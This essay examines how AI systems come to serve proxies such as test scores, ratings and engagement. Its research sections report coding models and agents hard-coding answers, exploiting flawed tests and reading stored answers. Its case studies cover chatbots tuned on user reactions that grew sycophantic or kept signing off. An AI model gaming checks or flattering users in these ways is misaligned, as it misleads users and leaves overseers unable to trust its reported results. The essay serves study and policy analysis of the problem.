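Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting the model's reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models do often hard-code the expected answers to software tests, but Turner classes this as finding an unintended solution, not as pursuing reward for its own sake. Since 2022, Turner has nonetheless come to see reward-seeking as more likely, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it.

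Even if Turner is right, users can still be harmed. A chatbot that flatters out of habit does the same damage as one that flatters to earn a good rating. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argues that training gives more influence to the patterns inside a model that produce high-scoring behaviour. These might be a drive for reward, a long-term aim that requires the model to score well for now, or a patchwork of habits. For example, if some of the tests are wrong, a coding model that tries to pass only the correct ones will score lower than one that passes them all. Turner's red-object example supports this reply, because selecting for high ratings also selects for flattery if the two reliably occur together.

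Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that developers don't optimise models arbitrarily hard. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the reward hacks that would have earned reward, so training can't reinforce those hacks. Developers also check a model on evidence they kept out of training before deciding whether to release it, which makes them less likely to release one with faults that those checks can reveal.

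Motives still matter for what happens after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that models that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A reader commenting on Turner's follow-up describes a possible middle case, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim at "solving the task" and sometimes do strange things to solve it that training never rewarded. The task such a model aims at may be closer to the reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the tests.

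### Models that learn to predict the evaluator

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for the ability to predict what an evaluator will accept, which is something between a habit and a desire for reward. They trained open models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set to measure the goal. The incomplete tests had three planted weaknesses. One let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

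In the main experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model, the average score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around training step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning they did well on the incomplete tests but almost completely failed the complete ones.

At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. The model became able to answer the first question at about step 27, the second at about step 47 and the third at about step 103. Frequent hacking began only at about step 164. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, those that did well on all three questions went on to average 37% hacks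 20 steps later.

The researchers also changed the tests partway through without telling the model. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model shifted to exploiting the third. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits. After they restored the flawed tests, the rate climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

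Larger models hacked much more often. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely showed the ability and hacked only 8% of the time, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for the 14-billion one. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but three sizes in one environment are too few to locate it precisely, and it may differ for other tasks. Knowledge of an exploit also didn't always lead to its use. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B did best on the questions but hacked only 48% of the time.

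The study doesn't refute Turner, because predicting an evaluator's verdict is different from valuing it, and the shifts between exploits happened during further training. But it weakens the hope that fixing the tests will erase what a model has learned about exploiting them. Beigi and colleagues tested only programming tasks with exploits they already knew about, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may also drive hacking. Their questions also prompted the model to think about flawed evaluators, so the answers show only what it could work out when asked. Whether a released model with fixed weights uses this ability depends on whether it meets an evaluator at run time.

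### Optimisation with fixed weights

Many deployed systems do encounter a score they can optimise. *Two notions of a goal* explains that after training ends, an agent no longer learns but can still optimise its actions. For example, a coding agent can write a program, run the tests, read the errors and try again until its test score rises.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked the features in combination. They passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs.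 Further attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

The visible test suites averaged 59 tests. If a run reports each result separately, it can return up to 59 bits, so two runs could provide more information than Claude Code's 92 release decisions. The agent also receives this information while working on the program being tested.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would also produce a gap. A widening gap also doesn't mean that the hidden score fell. The agents started from little more than an outline, so even a flawed program could be an improvement. The experiment shows that the proxy score outpaced the hidden score, but not that optimising the proxy did net harm.

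#### Feedback within a conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, did observe a fall in quality, without any updates to the model's weights. They had a language model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds while a second copy of the same model scored each draft and suggested changes. Human readers scored the essays using the same guide. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the readers', which dropped in the last round.

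When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation, the difference between the model's scores and the readers' was no longer statistically significant. A separate judge that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5, and readers' ratings of its later drafts improved. The models are old and the set of essays was small, so the result shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is now. Pan and colleagues also describe a parallel study in which repeated revision made tweets more engaging to simulated readers but also more toxic.

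Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared reinforcement learning with methods that leave weights fixed. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, covering matters such as airline tickets and drug patents, and had a model propose strategies that would score well under them. The prompts did not ask for loopholes. For 32 of the systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. Others contained planted loopholes and were set in realistic institutions or invented worlds. All four methods were allowed the same number of attempts.

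| Method | Weights change? | Loopholes found: real rules | Realistic planted | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Best-of-n sampling | No | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Evolutionary search | No | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Repeated prompting | No | 43% | 46% | 51% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, where a larger share of its strategies matched the known loopholes. But the other methods found most of what it found, and two of them beat it on the invented worlds. The gap was much larger in a single example about social media engagement, where reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. Wahi warns against treating that figure as a general multiplier.

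These figures come from a simulation in which another language model interpreted the strategies and judged the matches, so they don't measure real-world harm. Ordinary chatbots also don't make hundreds of attempts at each reply. But the comparison does show that knowing a system's weights are fixed tells us little about how much proxy-serving behaviour it can find when it has a score and enough attempts.

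#### Memory, personalisation and automatic prompt changes

In the essay experiment, whatever the model found in one conversation affected only that essay. Memory lets such effects accumulate. If a chatbot stores a note that a user dislikes criticism, every later reply to that user may become gentler, although neither the weights nor the release has changed. Wahi therefore argues that a system can adapt without any weight updates, and that a mistake in a shared prompt or memory can spread to many later answers. A count of release decisions would also miss personalisation, because each user's reactions could shape that user's version of the chatbot. The argument is plausible, but Wahi supports it with reasoning rather than measurements of chatbots with memory.

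More direct evidence comes from automated prompt tuning, in which one model rewrites another's instructions and the system keeps versions that score well. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is a field report on running such loops for contract review and other work. In one case, a data-processing bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The reviewing agent noticed that required tax clauses were missing, but the scoring system counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

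A typical run had only about five rounds, so its decisions to keep or reject a new prompt carried at most about five bits of information. But the optimiser also used written diagnoses of failed cases, which contain far more information than those decisions. In a separate incident, agents with access to files found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68% without access. This required only a score and a way to reach the answers, without training on those cases or a long series of releases.

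Prompt tuning can also bring real improvements. On Wahi's largest set of cases, it raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the optimiser could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 withheld from it. The report covers only one practitioner's own systems, with between 9 and 100 cases per set, so it can't show how often tuning goes wrong elsewhere.

### Which systems the argument covers

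The low-pressure argument is strongest for a chatbot that has fixed weights and no memory, and whose developer releases new versions infrequently and judges them by several criteria. Users' reactions put little pressure on such a system after release. The argument doesn't cover earlier training, which may have pushed the model hard towards high human ratings or test scores. A released model can keep the resulting habits for as long as people use it.

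The argument is weaker for a product whose developer tests dozens of changes a month on many users. It fails for models that a developer continually retrains on user feedback, and for systems that automatically rewrite their own prompts to raise a score. It also fails for coding agents that keep working until the tests pass, however rarely the underlying model changes. For chatbots with memory, the argument could hold or fail, depending on what they store and how it affects their replies.

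Low-pressure systems count against the claim that pressure must grow with the number of users. A developer can serve a billion people with a model that learns nothing from them. But developers can also choose to increase the pressure. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which runs an A/B testing platform, and put Statsig's founder in charge of technology for its applications. The A/B testing post describes the pressure as low at the time and presents the purchase as a hint that this might be changing.

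## The case that customers and law can reward restraint

If developers choose how hard to optimise a proxy, anyone who can change how profitable that choice is can influence it. Companies chase ratings and return visits because doing so is profitable, and on this view they will stop once customers leave, courts award damages or regulators impose fines. The two-firm table showed that a large enough penalty makes restraint the better choice for both firms, but it did not show whether customers and laws impose a penalty that large in practice.

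Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can transform society, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can still govern it with familiar tools such as liability, safety standards and regulation. They describe races to cut corners on safety as an old problem that societies have handled industry by industry. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals. A crash is easy to trace to the car, and it damages the company's reputation at once.

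In the essay's contrasting example, neither customers nor regulators did much to protect users when TikTok's success pushed rival social media companies towards feeds chosen by recommender systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation is that it is very hard to show that a feed caused a particular person's depression, and researchers still disagree about the effects.

By this reasoning, markets should discipline the makers of coding agents much better than the makers of flattering chatbots, because customers can often trace a coding agent's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy approach has a similar limit. *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as the main protection against catastrophe, and resilience works best when people notice the harm early. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that their argument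 does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes. Someone can therefore accept their outlook and still want strict rules on how companies design chatbots today.

### How assistants earn money

Advertising rewards attention most directly. Each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad, so revenue can rise with use even when the user gains nothing.

A company that charges a flat subscription has a strong incentive to get subscribers to renew, but not to keep them chatting longer, because a subscriber who chats for twice as long pays the same and costs more to serve. At $20 a month, if 95% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If 96% renew, the average rises to 25 months and $500. That one percentage point of retention raises revenue per subscriber by 25%, and the experiments on affirming chatbots suggest that flattery is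 one way to get it. Replacing ads with subscriptions therefore changes the proxy from time spent to renewals, which is an improvement only if people renew because the chatbot helped them.

Business customers are better placed to check what they are buying. A software company can give two coding agents the same list of bugs and see whose fixes pass review. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it is useful. A developer that sells to businesses has to close that gap or lose the contract. But business buyers use proxies too, such as the number of tickets closed, and the person who signs the contract may never use the product. Developers who charge by usage also earn more when an agent takes more steps, and the customer can't easily tell whether those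 steps were necessary.

OpenAI earns money in all these ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside consumer subscriptions, business products and usage fees, and says ads help pay for the free tier of a product with more than a billion weekly users. The company launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports annualized ad revenue of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season and $1 billion in August.

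Ad revenue is still a small part of the business. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and even the pace after Cyber Monday would be under 9% of that. Three billion dollars a year is less than $3 per weekly user, while one subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year, more than 80 average users bring in through ads. For now, OpenAI has a commercial reason not to spoil ChatGPT for the sake of ads, though that reason will weaken if ad revenue keeps growing this fast.

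OpenAI said in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT by whether people accomplish what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. When it announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that ads would not influence answers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a dedicated system that uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers. Keeping this system apart from the one that writes the answers resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured work to a separate worker. The separation would be less effective if the company compared versions of the whole product by revenue.

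Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and rely on business contracts and subscriptions for revenue. It promoted this promise in Super Bowl commercials, evidently expecting customers to reward it. Google sells subscriptions to its Gemini assistant and shows ads in its search engine's AI features. Meta's assistant is free, and in December 2025 the company began using people's conversations with it to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in every region.

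Customers can see whether a chatbot shows ads, but they can't see which numbers its developer uses to choose between versions, so companies' statements about what they optimise are hard to check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model, or arranged independent verification of the changes it promised after withdrawing its sycophantic update. A company can therefore win customers more easily by giving up ads than by giving up flattery.

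### Banning a proxy, or the features that raise it

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One of its clearest results was the end of a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that gave users in the EU points for watching and liking videos. The European Commission, which enforces the law, opened a case in April 2024. TikTok withdrew the scheme and promised not to bring it back to the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that promise legally binding.

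The larger cases are moving more slowly. On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" and breach the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless" and promised to fight it. In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.

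These findings concern features that increase engagement, not the use of engagement as a proxy. TikTok could remove infinite scroll and still rank videos by how long people are likely to watch them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, comes closer to addressing the ranking itself. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. This finding is also preliminary, so TikTok can respond before any final decision.

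In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the finding, which echoes research by Amnesty International, but argues that lasting change needs clear, binding rules rather than minor adjustments. A ban on ranking by predicted watch time would be one such rule, but it would be hard to enforce because a company could switch to a closely correlated measure, such as the chance that a user reopens the app within the hour.

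California legislators considered something similar for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An early version of the state's bill would have required companies to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or using other techniques that encourage excessive use. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill.

### Requiring another option

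A milder rule lets the company keep its proxy but gives users a way to avoid it. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This protects only people who choose that feed, and a company can make choosing it inconvenient. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of feed, because its apps had been switching them back to the personalised one.

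The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York mostly interrupt use instead of changing what companies optimise. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it isn't human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. A chatbot could still flatter a teenager between reminders. Both laws also require procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide. California's goes further by letting people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

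### Putting a price on harm

Liability leaves a company free to choose its proxy but makes it pay for some of the damage. The first such jury verdict over social media design came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm, and awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies began appeals in July.

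US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers avoided this by arguing about features such as autoplay instead of the content of any video. If the verdict survives the appeals, others can use the same approach. Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, but This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 similar lawsuits, and 2,000 verdicts of that size would cost $12 billion.

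Companies have since preferred to settle. Meta settled with a teenager in the middle of a trial, Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported on 30 October. Three days later, Snap became the last of four companies to settle with two teenagers whose case was due for trial that month, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Settlements attach a financial cost to the design without establishing whether it was unlawful, so they give other companies less guidance than a verdict would.

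In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Orders of this kind carry no penalty for the conduct under study, but they let a regulator see the measures a company uses to judge its own product, which customers can't see.

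### Meta's settlement and its rivals

The settlement in the largest US case combines payments with changes to the product. On 26 August 2026, just over a week into a trial in California, Meta settled child-safety claims by 47 states and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports.

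Under the settlement described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta will pay $12 billion, limit teenagers' night-time use and total daily time, hide like counts by default, and let teenagers switch to a chronological feed. Infinite scroll will remain. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent restrictions and take on comparable payments, Meta will owe roughly another $5 billion and will tighten the time limits.

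This condition is strong evidence for the economic form of the inevitability claim. Meta has accepted some restraint alone, but it will accept more only if its competitors do too, as a firm would if it feared losing teenagers to apps with looser limits. The condition also shows a way to relieve that competitive pressure, because a legal agreement can make one company's restraint depend on everyone else's. Less generously, Meta may just want its competitors to bear the same costs.

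Keller (2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*) knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama. TikTok pays $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's. If other states accept terms like Alabama's, TikTok's obligations may not count as equivalent to Meta's, and Meta's tighter limits may never take effect.

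Keller also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevents US states from imposing many such rules by law. Settlements get around this, but in private and without giving affected users a chance to object. They are a less dependable source of restraint than legislation because a company has to agree to each one, and someone may still challenge the terms in court.

### A bank that dropped its proxy

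Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, gave up a proxy altogether after being fined. For years it had judged branches and their staff by how many products they sold to each customer, and managers aimed for eight per household. The bank wanted lasting relationships with customers who trusted it with more of their finances, but staff who feared for their jobs met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million over about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Within a week, the bank announced that it would end sales goals in its branches, and it did so on 1 October.

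Giving up the goals reduced the number of new accounts. The bank opened about 44% fewer current accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier, although the scandal must have driven away some customers too, and some of the earlier accounts had been fake. The bank survived and later based branch pay more on customer service and on how much customers used their accounts. So a large company in a competitive industry can drop a central proxy within weeks.

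But it did so only after years of harm and warnings. An internal memo in 2004 had recommended reducing or eliminating sales goals. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in 2013, and the city sued in 2015. Over about five years the bank dismissed some 5,300 employees for improper sales while keeping the targets that had encouraged those sales. The fine was under 1% of the bank's annual profit, so the publicity and the threat of further action probably mattered more. Much larger penalties followed, including a limit on the bank's size that lasted from 2018 to 2025 and a $3 billion settlement in 2020.

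The bank's managers seem to have kept the goals for so long largely because rising sales per household looked like success to them and to investors. Competition doesn't explain the delay very well, because the fake accounts brought in only a few million dollars in fees and the bank could have stopped them much earlier at little direct cost. Engagement is harder for a social media company to give up, because every extra minute of attention earns advertising revenue. The bank's case is therefore a better guide to proxies like thumbs-up rates, which developers value mainly as a sign that users are happy, than to engagement.

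### Late penalties and small harms

Delay makes penalties less effective. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For TikTok's parent ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, that would be about $11 billion. But if a feature adds profit worth 2% of turnover every year, the maximum fine cancels only three years of gains, or a year and a half on average if regulators succeed in half of such cases. The Commission opened its case on TikTok's design in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores a final decision, which would make it expensive to keep the feature afterwards, but waiting may be profitable until then.

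Courts also respond better to severe harm to one person than to slight harm to many. If a flattering chatbot leads ten million people into decisions that cost them $5 each, the harm totals $50 million, but nobody will sue over $5. A regulator or a group lawsuit could combine the claims, but only if someone had measured the harm. Measuring it would usually take an experiment comparing people who used different versions of the chatbot, and the developer is best placed to run one. Requiring companies to share the results of such tests might therefore help more than raising fines.

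### Competitors abroad and compliance targets

These laws generally apply based on where the users are, which limits the advantage of foreign competitors. The Commission has brought similar cases against a Chinese-owned platform and an American one, and neither can gain an edge over the other in Europe by following its home country's rules. But a company can keep the more profitable design everywhere else, as Meta can outside the United States under its settlement. The makers of small apps are harder to find and punish, and when people download a model and run it themselves, there may be no operator to fine.

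The rules also create new proxies. Regulators want children to be safe but have to check what they can measure, such as reminders shown, minutes spent or the accuracy of age checks. A company that must limit teenagers to a fixed number of minutes a day may try to make those minutes more compelling. One that must show a reminder every three hours can design it so that users dismiss it without reading. Both would meet the target without serving its purpose, just as a coding agent can pass incomplete tests without solving the problem.

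Meta's settlement helps prevent this by giving an independent auditor access to the company's staff, internal documents and raw data. The auditor can look for harms that the time limits miss. But most of the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and Bansal and Hendrix quote a researcher who expects the states to have to keep the reports confidential. In that case, parents and outside researchers could not tell whether spending less time on Meta's apps had made teenagers better off.

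## What happened when chatbots and coding agents were tuned on their users

Few companies publish what happens when they tune a model on its users' reactions. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have, and each describes at least one time the tuning went wrong. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

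### An update that did well in tests

In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback and memory, gave it fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

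This can happen without anyone deciding to care less about accuracy. In the earlier example of pleasantness and accuracy, if a developer gives pleasantness more weight and changes nothing else, accuracy still gets a smaller share of the effort.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. In early 2023, OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned daily or weekly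 had become an important measure.

HH then went to the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific objection, and better tests alone would not have prevented the launch. The company would also have needed a rule for what to do when the testers' judgment conflicted with the numbers.

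OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company launched HH because the people who had tried it liked it. Their approval was poor evidence about whether it was sycophantic, since people tend to like agreeable chatbots.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, about opening a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then on Monday started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

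The episode supports the inevitability claim in one respect, because a company that knew about sycophancy and had written rules against it still released a model that improved the proxy but undermined the goal. But the damage was visible within a weekend, and OpenAI withdrew the version even though it had raised the rate at which users came back.

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. People had publicly mocked HH for its blatant flattery, but GG remained the default for months.

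The thumbs-up signal was also only part of the cause. A *Wall Street Journal* report, republished under licence by To Vima, describes a much larger source of pressure. Researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. People involved in the training said colleagues credited the model with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

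Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already studied users' wellbeing more systematically, surveying more than 4,000 users and running a month-long trial with 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Distress may cause heavy use as well as result from it, but either way, a company that measures success by heavy use will count some of its most troubled users as successes.

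OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would help less when users stay attached to a flattering chatbot for months, as many of GPT-4o's admirers did.

The main fix for sycophancy came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the new default model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

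OpenAI had corrected the faults of one proxy by adding another. A model trained this way might avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects, and further scores from the same method would not reveal the rest. However, the live results suggest that the improvement extended beyond the test conversations. Outside OpenAI, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had produced 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

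#### The price of the repair

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and the accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

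In December, Altman reportedly called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a call for more engagement even if sycophancy also increases, but the phrase could equally mean using feedback more carefully. Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. That target is harder to interpret charitably, because it is a preference proxy on which rivals compete publicly.

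OpenAI partly fits the case sought in the section on competition, that of a company that knew its chatbot was too agreeable, could have corrected it, and held back for fear of losing users. Altman said in late October that GPT-4o was harming some users, yet promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. But OpenAI had already made a less sycophantic model the default for everyone else, and despite competitive pressure it kept that model when usage became a concern.

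OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, so the company lost little by retiring it. That figure understates demand for the model, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

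OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy but covers emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users designed to elicit bad replies. On self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for Plus and Pro subscribers, broke the company's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous default. On emotional reliance, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, though OpenAI treats the two rates as comparable. The company saw no increase in such replies in tests with real users, released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

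As in April 2025, the company went ahead after results from live users conflicted with a warning. This time the live tests looked for undesirable replies instead of asking whether people liked them, which is a much better reason to proceed. But serious cases are rare, so a small trial can easily miss an increase.

### Turning up the weight on users' reactions

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of a similar signal at Meta. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the Meta AI chatbot, varying only how much weight training gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.

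Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. Users leave hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, but the researchers chose this signal because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They mixed the model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

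| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both tuned versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

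Han and colleagues recommend the lower weight, which they found limited the problem. They saw no repeated goodbyes from that version, but more than half of the underlying shift remained, and its replies contained "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline's. Per million replies, it received about 97 extra hearts and produced about 12,800 extra goodbyes. The gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from under 1% to about 19%.

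If the goal is to serve users, part of the fall in helpfulness could be a correction, because the helpfulness score predicts what paid annotators would prefer, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators are a stand-in for users. But the heart predictor was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, so hearts can't replace the other rewards, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They write that some trade-off seems unavoidable with a fixed optimisation budget.

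Pressure to please users doesn't always produce the fault that critics expect. This chatbot ended conversations early rather than prolonging them, so a monitor that checked only for excessive engagement would have missed the problem.

#### When engagement is the target

Some developers of companion chatbots optimise engagement openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early system on the Chai platform, with reward models trained on 50 million partial conversations and tested by whether more users came back. Meta has done this on a larger scale for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

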